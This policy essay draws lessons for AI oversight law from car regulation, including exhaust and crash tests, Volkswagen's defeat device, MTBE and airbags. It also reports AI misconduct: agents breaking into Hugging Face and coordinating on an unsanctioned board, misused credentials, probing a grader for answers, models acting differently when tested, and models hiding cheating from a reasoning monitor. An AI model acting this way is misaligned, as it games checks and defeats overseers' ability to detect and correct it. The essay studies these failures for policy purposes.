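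Developers have promised outsiders more access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator inside the company could watch training as it happens instead of receiving a finished model shortly before release. But because these are only pledges, the companies could still end the arrangements, as Chrysler ended its arrangement with Engelhard. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause development.

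Legislation could give independent organisations more secure access and paying customers. California's new testing framework will bring them more business if developers need a favourable test result to sell a model, or at least benefit from having one. The White House accord also includes an outside auditor, but it creates less demand because it is voluntary.

### What an outsider can build

Engelhard could test a catalytic converter without Ford's engine drawings by putting it on a finished car, driving 50,000 miles and measuring the exhaust. Other devices required more cooperation from carmakers, and AI oversight methods also vary in how much cooperation they need from AI developers.

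| Device or method | What an outside company needs |
|---|---|
| Oxidation catalyst | A finished car and unleaded petrol |
| Three-way catalyst | A carmaker willing to control its fuel mixture with a sensor |
| Airbag | Crash tests of each model |
| TCAS II | A published standard and transponders already in use |
| Monitoring of an AI agent's actions | Records of its commands and tool use |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | The full reasoning, which developers often hide from customers |
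| Detectors inside the model | Its internal activity while it runs |
| Oversight during training | The model, control of its training and enough computing |

The comparison with the catalyst fails for an overseer that scores a model's answers during training, because the scoring changes the model and so cannot be added afterwards. An outside company would have to take part in the training run, which is among a developer's most closely guarded secrets, or repeat the run at enormous cost.

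Outsiders can develop training methods on smaller, openly available models, and Chen and colleagues found that theirs still worked on larger ones. That is encouraging, but the leading models may differ in more than size. Martian has proposed that laboratories release small models trained like their largest ones, which would reduce those differences and give an outside company something like the finished car that Engelhard had.

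Monitoring and testing are easier to sell separately. A bank that runs AI agents on its own computers holds the records of what they do, so it can buy a monitor from whichever company makes the best one, without the developer's permission. Monitoring of actions is also the oversight method closest to ready, so a law could require it soonest, and it is the one that independent suppliers could most easily provide. If a supplier showed that its monitor could catch as many problems as OpenAI's system using a quarter of the computing, other developers would find it harder to argue that monitoring costs too much.

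However, this market would not reach a developer's internal work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test run by OpenAI, so no customer could have bought a monitor for them. Outsiders learned the details of the agents' conduct only afterwards, when METR reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board.

A legislature could encourage suppliers by copying California's 1963 law. The duty to monitor would begin a set time after a regulator certified that an independent monitor worked at a reasonable cost, and developers could still build their own. The supplier would need the right to test its monitor on records from the developer's most capable model, under conditions that protect trade secrets. The law would also have to stop developers from cutting off a supplier for giving evidence against them.

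Carmakers' joint research is a warning for AI developers too. AI developers already cooperate on safety through the Frontier Model Forum, and Amodei has called for the industry to coordinate the pace of its work. Sharing methods could spread good oversight faster, but developers could also use the same meetings to agree on a position that a method is not ready. Once every developer has signed it, the regulator can no longer get an independent view from inside the industry. The 1982 judgment suggests a workable boundary for a law on AI oversight, which would let developers do research together but forbid any agreement to delay a safeguard or to keep a member from giving regulators its own assessment.

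## How compliance is measured, and whether AI oversight can be measured

When Engelhard announced in 1972 that its converter had lasted 50,000 miles, Ford objected that the test had not followed the EPA's driving cycle. The objection mattered because a car pollutes more when it is cold, when it accelerates and when its catalyst is old. A limit of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile therefore means little until a regulator has specified how to drive the car, how to collect the exhaust and how to allow for age. A rule that set a minimum standard for AI oversight would also need to define how to test it.

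### The exhaust test

The EPA's driving cycle began as a real drive. *Development of the Federal Urban Driving Schedule* (1973) describes how engineers recorded a car's speed over a typical drive on a 12-mile road route called LA4. They shortened the record to 7.5 miles while preserving features such as average speed, idling time and the number of stops. They then compared cars' emissions on the short and full versions.

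In the laboratory, a driver follows this speed record with the car's wheels turning on rollers. Equipment mixes the exhaust with air and continuously collects a fixed proportion of it, according to the regulation's text on CaseMine, a legal database. According to DieselNet, a reference site on engine emissions, the first phase starts with a cold engine and lasts 505 seconds, and the second runs until 1,372 seconds. The driver then stops the engine for about ten minutes and repeats the first phase with the engine hot. The car covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 miles per hour, with a top speed of 56.7.

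The exhaust from each phase goes into its own bag. Analysts weight the cold start by 0.43 and the hot start by 0.57, as if 43% of trips began with a cold engine. If $C$, $S$ and $H$ are the grams of a pollutant from the cold start, the middle phase and the hot start, the result is approximately

$$E = \frac{0.43\,C + S + 0.57\,H}{7.5}$$

Suppose a car emits 4 grams of hydrocarbons in the cold phase, 0.5 in the middle phase and 1 after the hot start. It scores 0.37 grams per mile and passes. If it emitted one more gram in the cold phase, which covers the first eight minutes while the catalyst is still warming up, it would score 0.43 and fail.

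To allow for wear, the EPA multiplied the result by the deterioration factor that it and the carmakers had disputed in 1972. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, engineers find this factor by testing a car at intervals as it builds up mileage and fitting a straight line to the results. By 1998 cars had to stay within the limits for 100,000 miles or ten years, and carmakers could age the parts on a test bench instead of driving the distance. The EPA's *Control of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (1998) described the existing system and proposed a new one.

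All of this predicts how production cars will behave from a few cars built before production starts. The EPA could check the prediction by testing cars as they left the assembly line, and it could suspend or revoke the certificate if they failed. It could also test cars that people had been driving for years and, if those failed, make the manufacturer repair the whole class at its own expense. The threat of a recall, which cost far more than a test, gave carmakers a reason to build durable controls.

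In 1999 the EPA shifted more of its compliance effort to cars already in use. *Control of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (1999) required carmakers to test samples of their cars at about one and four years old. The EPA could withdraw its approval of a carmaker's method of forecasting wear if the method predicted badly. The D.C. Circuit had faulted the agency in 1973 for a forecast that nobody could check, but under the new rule every forecast would be compared with test results within a few years. The EPA also considered letting companies certify their own cars but rejected the idea, partly because a recall comes only after the pollution has happened.

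The EPA's driving cycle went out of date. In preparing a revision, the agency recorded how people drove, built new cycles from the data and found significant emissions in conditions that the old cycle left out. The EPA's *Final Regulations for Revisions to the Federal Test Procedure* (1996) lists these gaps, which included hard acceleration, high speeds and the use of air conditioning. From model year 2000, cars had to pass a supplementary test. For more than two decades, a car could meet the limits without cheating and still pollute more on the road than in the test. A test of AI monitors based on the work that agents do today would probably go out of date much sooner.

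### The crash test and the unfinished dummy

The airbag rule also set numerical limits for crash tests with dummies. In the version that carmakers challenged in court, the test was a 30-mile-per-hour crash into a fixed barrier. The dummy's chest could slow at no more than 60 times the acceleration of gravity, apart from very brief peaks, and the load on its upper legs could not exceed 1,400 pounds. Its head could score no more than 1,000 on an index that combined the strength and duration of the blows. The full rule, due in August 1975, added angled, side and rollover crashes.

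In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), carmakers argued before the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the 1966 safety law let NHTSA require only devices that were ready to install. The court disagreed and ruled that the agency could force the development of new technology. One reason was that a House committee had rejected an industry proposal to tie the standards to the manufacturers' own pace of innovation. The law also required the agency to consider whether a standard was "practicable", and the judges saw no point in that instruction if the agency could require only devices that already existed.

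The court said NHTSA could not demand the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business. It also said that if the devices still needed work as the date approached, the agency should consider extending the time, changing the project or abandoning it.

The carmakers won their challenge to the test. The 1966 law required standards "in objective terms", which the majority took to mean that a test must give identical results when repeated under identical conditions, and that instruments, not people's opinions, must decide the outcome. The dummy did not qualify because its specification allowed a neck of any stiffness from very flexible to very stiff, which changed the forces on the head, and left similar latitude in the construction of the chest and head. Two laboratories could each build a dummy that met the specification, crash identical cars and disagree about whether they passed.

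The specification for the test dummy came from the Society of Automotive Engineers, whose own subcommittee had said that it described a research tool and could serve only as a guide. NHTSA replied that the dummy was the best available. It also promised not to penalise a carmaker whose car had passed a proper test if the agency's own test failed only because of differences between dummies. The court called this promise illusory, because officials would have to judge whether such differences had caused the failure. It ruled that the government can make manufacturers develop a new safety device but cannot make them develop the instrument that measures it at the same time. It struck out the dummy specification and told NHTSA to delay the deadline until a reasonable time after it had issued a better one.

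Judge William Miller dissented on this point. He read "objective" as "measurable", and the injury limits were measurable. He thought test methods advance only when new technology needs them, so waiting for a finished test "puts the cart before the horse". The industry could help develop the dummy along with the airbag, he argued, provided that NHTSA published the complete specification a reasonable time before the rule took effect. Neither side would have penalised a carmaker under an unfinished test, but they disagreed about whether the deadline could stand while the test was being finished.

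Miller feared that the ruling would postpone the airbag indefinitely, but specifying the dummy did not take long. Rhule, Rhule and Donnelly explain in *The Process of Evaluation and Documentation of Crash Test Dummies* that in 1973 NHTSA created a new section of the regulations for dummies and issued a much more detailed specification for the first one, the Hybrid II. Secretaries of Transportation later delayed the airbag for other reasons.

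According to NHTSA staff, the agency has since approved dummies by buying several, from each manufacturer if there is more than one, taking them apart and comparing every piece with public drawings. It strikes the head, neck, chest and knees in the laboratory, then uses the dummy in simulated and real crashes. For a new lower leg, it accepted responses within 10% of the average from repeated tests on several samples. Two companies' versions of a ten-year-old child dummy weighed 77.15 and 78.08 pounds, and the specification was 77.61 pounds, plus or minus 2. Laboratories typically repeat the checks on a dummy immediately before and after each official crash test.

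Anyone drafting a best-available requirement for AI oversight should worry about how to test compliance. A legislature can reasonably tell developers to use the best available method, because an imperfect method is better than none. NHTSA discovered that using the best available test is harder to justify, because a firm that faces a penalty needs to know whether it has passed. American courts would not have to apply the 1972 definition to a law on AI, and Congress could choose Miller's looser one, but a fined developer would certainly raise the same complaint.

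The court also sent back part of the rule because soft-top cars could never pass the rollover test, and Congress had not meant to abolish convertibles. A test that scores monitors on a model's written reasoning could similarly rule out any model that writes down little of its reasoning. Excluding those models may be sensible, as banning unreadable agents would be, but lawmakers should make that decision openly and not leave it to whoever designs the test.

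### Volkswagen

The exhaust test was objective by any court's standard, but Volkswagen cheated on it for years with a defeat device, a feature that makes a product perform well in tests and worse in use.

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. The engineers fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them in and around Californian cities, taking one as far as Seattle. The two Volkswagens had passed tests on rollers in a California laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

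Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars to update their software. California's regulator tested them again in 2015 and found that they still emitted too much. California and the EPA then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models without an explanation. This pressure, rather than a fine, led Volkswagen to admit in September 2015 that it had installed software to cheat the tests. The EPA said that the software detected a test from the speed, the running time of the engine, the air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is tested on rollers. Outside the test, the software weakened the emission controls. Volkswagen had put it in roughly 480,000 cars in the United States and about 11 million worldwide.

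The U.S. Code of Federal Regulations' *Emission Regulations for 1977 and Later Model Year New Light-Duty Vehicles* requires all emission controls designed for production cars to be functioning during the test, and Volkswagen's were. The checks on older cars that the EPA introduced in 1999 didn't expose the software either, because they also took place in a laboratory on the official cycles. In 1998, seven truck engine makers had already settled with the government over similar software, which saved fuel at steady speeds by letting out more nitrogen oxides.

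A week after announcing the case, the EPA told carmakers that it might look for defeat devices by testing any car in conditions that drivers could reasonably expect to meet. Carmakers could no longer know the whole test in advance. The European Union, which had been preparing an on-road test before the scandal, made it compulsory for new models from September 2017. At first, it allowed nitrogen oxide emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

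Portable instruments could expose Volkswagen because a gram of nitrogen oxides is the same on a road as in a laboratory. The instruments measured emissions, so nobody had to judge whether the car had done wrong at a given moment.

### Four requirements

The car cases suggest that a measure must meet four requirements before a regulator can attach a penalty to it. The table compares how well the two car tests and a test of AI oversight meet them.

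| Requirement | Exhaust test | Crash test | AI oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quantity tied to harm | Grams of pollutant | Forces on a stand-in for a person | Share of harmful actions missed, if people agree what counts |
| A repeatable procedure | Fixed cycle, bagged exhaust | Dummy built to public drawings | Possible with fixed cases and a fixed grader |
| A known right answer | An instrument reads it | An instrument reads it | Only where somebody planted or solved the problem |
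| A subject that cannot recognise the test | Volkswagen's cars could | Makers can design for the test, but sell the same car | Increasingly doubtful |

The number of missed problems is a good measure in principle, but it depends on who grades them, as OpenAI's low-severity rating of its model's logins showed. A regulator would need written categories that two reviewers would apply in the same way, such as "used a credential that the task did not supply". It could then measure how often the reviewers disagree, much as NHTSA compares crash-test dummies from two makers.

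Developers often use another AI model as the grader. If that model and its settings stay fixed, it can return nearly the same score each time, which would satisfy much of the Sixth Circuit's 1972 definition of objectivity. It could also be wrong in the same way each time. The court ruled only on repeatability, not on whether the dummy predicted injuries to real people. To check an AI grader's accuracy, testers would have to compare samples of its verdicts with those of human experts.

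The third requirement is the hardest for AI. A regulator can take a random sample of an agent's real work, much as it can test a car on the road, but no instrument can count the harmful actions in the sample, so experts have to read it. If the work is too difficult for them to judge, the regulator can't get a count from the sample, however large it is. Testers can avoid this difficulty by planting problems, because they know where they put them, but this measures only the problems that testers can think of.

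### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise emissions tests, but AI models may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use much better than chance, though not yet as well as people could. Anthropic reported the same year that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of this suspicion, it misbehaved more often in some tests. In 2026, OpenAI was cautious about Astra's clean results partly because of the same concern.

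If a model can tell when it is being tested, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. This is a problem for regulators even though the evidence above doesn't establish that models generally behave well because they detect a test. The most direct evidence, the Anthropic experiment, found an effect in only some cases.

In a test of AI oversight, both the monitor and the agent it watches could recognise that they are being tested. The agent might avoid trying anything harmful, leaving the monitor nothing to catch. The monitor might be more suspicious of artificial-looking cases than of real ones, and so score better than it would in real use. Replaying recorded actions avoids the first problem, because the agent is no longer there to react, but not the second.

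The law on defeat devices also depends on there being a deliberate design that investigators can find. In Volkswagen's case, they could read the software and question the people who ordered it. If an AI model learned during training to behave differently when tested, there might be no instruction to find and nobody who intended to cheat. A law for AI would do better to define the fault as a difference in behaviour between testing and normal use, whatever caused it, and to make the developer responsible for looking for one.

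A regulator could look for such a difference without knowing the right answers. It could run the same monitor over the model's test records and a random sample of its real work, and compare how often the monitor raises a serious flag in each. Real work may be harder or stranger than the tests, so a gap would justify an investigation but not a fine. The West Virginia engineers' first results also justified an investigation, and regulators took more than a year after those results to get an admission.

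### Results and effort

The share of planted faults that a monitor catches is the closest equivalent to grams per mile among the measures a law might use. Testers insert problems into an agent's records, such as a hidden flaw in a program or a command that copies private data to an outside address, and count how many the monitor reports. This share measures a result, but it must be paired with the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flags everything would catch every fault.

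An overseer's accuracy on tasks whose answers are withheld from it also measures a result, though in a test rather than in deployment. The debate experiments used this measure. The tasks must be too hard for the overseer alone, but their answers must be known or checkable. For now, specialists can supply the answers, or a computer can check a mathematical proof. As models surpass the specialists, fewer suitable tasks will remain, and those may not resemble the work where oversight matters most. The measure is more useful for choosing between methods than for certifying a system.

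The share of activity monitored measures effort. Anyone with the records can check it, and a model cannot change it by recognising a test. But a developer could monitor 100% of its work with a monitor that never flags anything. The amount of computing used for oversight is an even weaker measure. OpenAI's estimate of 20% helps in judging cost, but a legal minimum at that level would penalise a developer who could do the same job with 5%. A comparable vehicle emissions rule would set the amount of platinum in a catalytic converter without limiting what leaves the exhaust pipe.

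Coverage still belongs in the rule, because a catch rate describes only the work that a monitor sees. If a monitor covers a share $s$ of the work and catches a share $c$ of the problems there, and problems are spread evenly, the developer catches

$$s \times c$$

of them all. A monitor that catches 95% of problems in 60% of the work stops 57% of them. A cheaper one that catches 80% and covers everything stops 80%. The assumption of even spread can fail badly, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

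### How many planted cases

Suppose a monitor catches every one of $n$ planted problems. It would be a mistake to conclude that it never misses. If its true miss rate is $m$, and the cases are independent, the chance of no misses in $n$ cases is $(1-m)^n$. To find the largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5%:

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{which gives}\quad m \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

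If a monitor catches all $n$ planted cases, its miss rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% of problems therefore takes 300 planted cases without a miss, and showing that it misses fewer than 0.1% takes 3,000. If the monitor misses one case, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and the 1% claim needs roughly 470 cases.

Small tests also fail many good monitors. One that misses 0.5% of problems, half the permitted rate, would get through 300 cases without a miss only 22% of the time. Developers would therefore want to retake the test, but retakes also make it easier for worse monitors to pass. A monitor with a true miss rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of a clean run. If its developer may try ten times with fresh cases and report the best result, the chance of at least one clean run rises to about 40%. A regulator would have to count every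 attempt, so somebody other than the developer should keep the cases and the record of their use.

Writing 3,000 cases at two hours each would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work. An AI model could write them faster, but the formula assumes that each case is an independent trial. If the 3,000 cases are variations on ten ideas, a monitor that misses one variation will tend to miss the others on the same idea, so a regulator would learn little more from them than from ten cases.

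Estimating a monitor's miss rate from planted cases also assumes that those cases resemble the real ones. If one real problem in ten is of a kind that no tester has thought of, and the monitor misses half of those, its true miss rate is at least 5%, however many familiar problems the testers plant. Each real incident that a monitor missed should therefore go into the next set of cases, along with problems from testers who have not seen the existing set.

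Planted cases would lose their value if developers had them, since developers could tune a monitor to those cases or leave them in a model's training data. Crash dummies do not raise this difficulty in the same form, and NHTSA insists that their drawings be free for anyone to use. An AI test would need to keep its current cases secret while making its rules public. The regulator could publish the categories of problem, the scoring method and a set of retired examples, and let an outside expert inspect the current cases if a developer disputed its result.

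### Whether the measure has to come first

The Sixth Circuit majority gave the legal reason for waiting: a firm cannot work toward a standard that the regulator has not defined. The practical reason is that once penalties depend on a poor measure, firms work to improve their scores on it. The automated researchers that probed an evaluation server for the correct labels did this when only a score was at stake. A premature rule for AI oversight could lead firms across the industry to adopt monitors that excel at catching familiar kinds of planted faults, and a regulator reading the results might think the problem was solved.

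Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend starting with broad duties, having regulators and outside parties closely watch how developers meet them, and making the requirements more specific over time. They expect specific rules for frontier AI to go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking while many safety practices are still young. Their approach partly assumes that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They acknowledge that principles give developers less certainty and cost more to enforce. A regulator that fined a developer for inadequate monitoring without a test of adequacy would be relying on the kind of official judgment that the 1972 court refused to accept.

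Waiting for a measure before regulating also has a flaw, because the ratchet effect discourages firms from developing measures as well as devices. A company that published a demanding test of its own monitors would also reveal its failures while its rivals disclosed nothing. NHTSA had been relying on a crash-test dummy that was widely known to be inadequate, and it issued a proper specification only after it had written a rule that depended on one and lost in court. The mandate and the lawsuit together produced the measure in about a year. With the exhaust law, too, the required cut came first and the limits in grams per mile came afterwards.

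The precedent supports forcing the development of a test when the remaining work is to specify it. In 1972, engineers already had dummies, instruments and some idea of what was wrong with the dummy's neck. Tests for monitors of agents' actions are at about that stage. Testers can plant faults, count misses and agree on categories, but they still need to write enough varied cases, keep them secret and settle who scores them. There is no comparable starting point for testing overseers of models much more capable than any person. Nobody knows how to write a test whose answers people can't check, and setting a deadline for more detailed specifications would not produce one.

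A law could treat the two differently. For monitoring, a trial period like the one in the 1989 collision-avoidance law could also give the regulator time to finish the test. Developers would report their results under a provisional procedure, and penalties for poor scores would begin a fixed time after the regulator published the final version. This would keep the deadline for the work in place while the test is unfinished, following Miller, and delay those penalties until it is done, following the majority. Failure to report could carry a fine from the beginning, because any court can determine whether a developer has submitted its figures.

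## Mandated remedies that caused new harm

A test can measure one kind of harm accurately and miss another. American car exhaust rules measured air pollution, and one remedy refiners adopted under them, a petrol additive called MTBE (methyl tertiary-butyl ether), polluted drinking water. Tests under the airbag rule measured the forces on a dummy the size of an average man, and some airbags that passed killed children and small women.

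### How a clean-air rule polluted wells

Lead ruined catalytic converters, so refiners needed another way to raise petrol's octane rating, and from the late 1970s some of them added 3% to 7% MTBE. In 1990 Congress created a second, larger use for MTBE as a source of oxygen. It required the most smog-ridden cities to sell reformulated petrol, a cleaner-burning blend with at least 2% oxygen by weight, from 1995. Extra oxygen helps fuel burn completely, which reduces carbon monoxide. Senators from farm states also wanted a bigger market for ethanol, another source of oxygen, which American distillers make mostly from maize.

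Refiners could use any additive that contained oxygen. MTBE is about a fifth oxygen, so the blend had to be about 11% MTBE by volume. MTBE cost less than ethanol, and refiners could send the finished blend through pipelines. Ethanol absorbs water in pipelines and then separates from the petrol, so it had to be shipped by other means and mixed in near the point of sale. By 1999, 87% of reformulated petrol contained MTBE, according to the Congressional Research Service's *MTBE in Gasoline* (2006). Reformulated petrol was about 30% of national sales, so roughly a quarter of all American petrol contained MTBE at that concentration.

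The air did improve, and Los Angeles officials credited the new petrol with cutting ozone, the main ingredient of smog, by 18% in the 1996 season after allowing for the weather. The oxygen's role is less clear, since a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that adding it did little to reduce ozone.

Underground tanks at filling stations had leaked for decades. Most components of petrol dissolve poorly in water, and bacteria in the soil gradually break them down, so the leaked petrol often stayed near the station. MTBE dissolves easily, moves about as fast as the groundwater and breaks down slowly. It tastes of turpentine, and some people can taste it at two parts per billion.

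In *MTBE*, his 2004 history of the additive, McGarity describes how it contaminated wells in Santa Monica, California. In 1995 the city found MTBE in one of its two wellfields. Levels rose sharply the next year, and the city closed all five wells there. Investigators then found MTBE from a different tank in the other wellfield. By 2001 Santa Monica had closed seven wells, which had supplied more than half of its water. One group of oil companies tentatively agreed to pay $30 million in damages and more than $200 million for a treatment plant.

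In 1998 the EPA appointed a panel of outside experts. Its report, EPA's *Achieving Clean Air and Clean Water* (1999), compares wells in areas that used oxygenated petrol with wells elsewhere:

| Share of wells with a detectable amount | MTBE | Benzene and similar components |
|---|---|---|
| Areas using oxygenated petrol with MTBE | 21% | 4% |
| Other areas | 2% | 2% |

Cities have more filling stations, which accounts for some of the gap. After adjusting for such differences, the panel still estimated that MTBE was four to six times more likely to be found where the programme applied.

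Most of the MTBE found in water supplies was at very low concentrations. Only about 1% of community water supplies in the high-use areas exceeded 20 parts per billion, the bottom of the EPA's advisory range for taste and smell. MTBE causes cancer in rats and mice, but by early 2000 nobody had reported a study of the health effects of drinking it. The proven harm was therefore foul-tasting water and the cost of cleaning it. Two studies by water utilities estimated that cost at $25 billion and $33 billion. A study sponsored by the oil industry estimated $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion, but it counted only costs that insurance, public funds and responsible owners would not cover.

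The panel advised Congress to drop the oxygen requirement and substantially reduce the use of MTBE. California's governor had already ordered a ban on MTBE in March 1999. The state then asked the EPA to waive the oxygen requirement, because otherwise its refiners would have to replace MTBE with ethanol. The law allowed a waiver only if the oxygen interfered with meeting an air standard, so water pollution was not grounds for one. The EPA refused in June 2001. A federal appeals court overturned the refusal in 2003, but California's refiners were switching to ethanol by then. About half the states eventually banned or restricted MTBE. Congress repealed the oxygen requirement in 2005, effective May 2006, seven years after the panel's advice.

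### What people knew at each decision

McGarity picks out five decisions at which the EPA or Congress could have prevented the pollution or made it much less severe.

| Decision | What people already knew | What the decision left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1973: EPA starts removing lead from petrol | Refiners expected to replace lead with other petrol components, such as benzene | Groundwater, though no American refiner yet planned to use MTBE |
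| 1979: EPA allows up to 7% MTBE | Its solubility was basic chemistry, and oil companies knew that many tanks leaked | Everything except exhaust emissions and damage to converters |
| March 1988: EPA agrees a programme of health tests with five oil companies | MTBE had been leaking into groundwater since 1980 | How it behaves in soil and, for the most part, the effects of drinking it |
| September 1988: EPA sets standards for tanks | Tanks with a single wall would leak more than tanks with two | The difficulty of removing MTBE from water |
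| 1990: Congress requires oxygen in petrol | The EPA had put MTBE on a priority list for drinking water in 1988 | Groundwater, which nobody mentioned in the debates |

Ignorance explains the first decision about the gasoline additive MTBE fairly well, but it explains the later ones poorly. In December 1986 the EPA's project manager told oil companies that the agency was worried about groundwater and that about 30% of more than 700,000 petroleum tanks leaked. ARCO, the oil company that first won approval for MTBE, had already assured the government that losses from tanks would be "extremely small". The industry's trade association had turned down suggestions from its own toxicology group to test MTBE in drinking water.

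In 1984, oil company engineers privately estimated that widespread use of the petrol additive MTBE would triple the number of polluted wells and make treatment five times as expensive. A year later, Exxon engineers recommended against adding it to the company's petrol nationwide. The EPA's tank standards nevertheless gave owners ten years to upgrade their tanks and let them keep installing single-walled ones. The agency justified this partly by saying that methods for cleaning up petroleum were widely available, but those methods worked much less well on MTBE.

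### The ingredient or the tanks

One explanation is that Congress should have set a standard for results instead of requiring an ingredient. Neff (2005), in *Congressional Action to Mandate Use of MTBE In Spite of Known Risks*, points out that a compromise before the Senate in 1990 would have set performance standards for cleaner fuel, but the Senate adopted an oxygen requirement instead. Several companies were already selling reformulated petrol with MTBE, but she says they used much less than the law later required. Under the requirement, refiners could not leave out the oxygen to protect groundwater.

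McGarity is less sure that the requirement caused the pollution. Congress never named MTBE, and oil companies chose it themselves. ARCO and Shell had launched MTBE blends as environmentally friendly petrol before the law passed, and an EPA official described oil companies as "tripping over themselves" to sell cleaner products. He thinks the same wells might have been polluted without any mandate. The law also directed the EPA to consider effects outside air quality when writing the detailed regulations, so the agency shares the blame.

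A performance standard would have helped only if it had covered more than air, because MTBE would still have been a cheap way to meet a limit on emissions alone. But Neff is right that such a limit would have let refiners use less MTBE and stop sooner once the problem was obvious.

The oil companies blamed the tanks. Lyondell, a chemical company that made MTBE, dissented from the panel's report, arguing that the report's water data came from before the 1998 deadline for upgrading tanks. Confirmed new leaks did fall, from about 12,000 in 2003 to 7,400 in 2005, which gives this argument some support. But the panel had also seen reports of leaks from upgraded tanks, and most of its members doubted that better tanks alone would protect water supplies. The engineers' warnings also weaken the argument, because companies that knew the tanks leaked had the best reason to keep a soluble chemical out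 of them.

### Airbags and the average man

The airbag rule set a required result, but only for an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30-mile-per-hour crash into a barrier.

To pass, the bag has to be full before the man reaches it. Suppose the car stops at a steady rate in a tenth of a second, and his chest starts 30 centimetres from the steering wheel. The car slows at about 134 metres per second squared while he keeps moving, so he covers the gap in

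$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.3}{134}} \approx 0.067 \text{ seconds}$$

An airbag must inflate very fast because the sensor uses up part of the time available to protect the occupant. The force does little damage to someone who meets the bag once it is full. But a short woman sitting close to the wheel, or an unbelted child thrown against the dashboard by hard braking, meets it while it is still inflating. An infant in a rear-facing seat has its head next to the airbag's cover. Early airbags inflated with the same force in minor crashes as in severe ones, so they killed people in collisions they would otherwise have survived.

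By May 1998 investigators had attributed the deaths of 99 people, 57 of them children, to airbags. By April 2005 NHTSA had confirmed 256 deaths. Airbags had saved an estimated 17,130 lives by then, or about 67 for each person killed. Estimates in the late 1990s suggested that airbags cut the risk of death by 11% to 14% for adults but raised it by about 21% for children under ten.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* explains that the agency temporarily changed its rule in March 1997 so that carmakers could quickly fit weaker air bags. The change let them test protection for unbelted people on a sled, which slows the car more gently than a wall does. Many 1998 models had smaller bags or bags that inflated with less pressure. Confirmed air bag deaths fell from 53 in 1997 to 24 in 1999, and NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2010) reports two in 2007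 and one in 2008. Campaigns to put children in the back seat also helped, so the new design does not account for the whole decline.

Later comparisons found no overall loss of protection from weaker airbags, so the original bags had apparently been more forceful than most people needed. The comparisons could not rule out a somewhat higher risk for some unbelted drivers. There had been reason for concern that weaker bags would protect adults less, because about 72% of the people airbags had saved by 2005 were unbelted, and NHTSA (2000) found that most of the lives were saved in crashes where the car's speed changed by more than 20 miles per hour.

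In May 2000 NHTSA issued the permanent rule that Congress had ordered two years earlier. It brought back the barrier test and added dummies of small women, children and infants. Carmakers could comply by using sensors that weaken the bag or switch it off when a small person is too close. The rule capped the test speed for unbelted dummies at 25 miles per hour. NHTSA's *High Speed Unbelted Test Requirement of FMVSS No. 208* (2000) considers carmakers' argument that a bag strong enough to protect an unbelted man at 30 miles per hour is less safe for a small woman sitting close to it.

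The consumer group Public Citizen protested that decision in *White House Caves in to Auto Industry Campaign of Fear* (2000). Its president, Joan Claybrook, who had run NHTSA in the late 1970s, accused carmakers of exploiting "the tragic deaths of children" to win a weaker test and avoid redesigning their profitable sport utility vehicles. Carmakers did have that interest, but the conflict between the two dummies was also real.

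### Harm that nobody counts

MTBE and the first airbags both did what the rules asked. Nobody cheated, as Volkswagen did. When a rule limits one kind of harm, a firm looks for the cheapest remedy that meets the limit, and the rule gives it no reason to avoid a remedy that increases some other harm. If $\Delta x$ is the change in the harm that the rule counts and $\Delta y$ the change in the harm that it doesn't, the public gains only if

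$$\Delta x + \Delta y < 0$$

A regulator who measures only the harm a mandate was meant to reduce will see a success whether or not the remedy does more harm than good. Airbags had a strongly favourable net effect overall but an unfavourable one for young children. The net effect of the fuel additive MTBE is hard to work out because it made the air cleaner in some cities and contaminated the water in others.

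The oxygen requirement specified an ingredient of petrol and the airbag rule specified a result for a crash-test dummy, but both overlooked people outside the test. The danger is greatest when the new harm falls on people the rule was not meant to help and another office is responsible for counting it. At the EPA, separate offices handled car emissions, toxic chemicals and underground tanks. McGarity doubts that merging them would have been enough, because staff often knew about the groundwater contamination but the agency lacked the political will to act.

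These cases don't show that mandates generally do more harm than good. Taking lead out of petrol protected many children from brain damage, and McGarity argues that it was worth doing despite the harm MTBE later caused.

### Training a model against its monitor

The number of flags from a chain-of-thought monitor does not measure how much the model's written reasoning reveals. Suppose a law required developers to keep the number of serious flags below some limit. The easiest way to comply might be to penalise the model in training whenever the monitor flags its reasoning. This could teach the model to behave better, or to misbehave without writing about it.

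In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks where it could cheat, for instance by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model monitored its reasoning, and the researchers lowered the reward when the monitor detected signs of cheating. A little of this training helped. With more, the model still cheated at a significant rate but stopped stating its intention in its reasoning, so the monitor no longer caught it.

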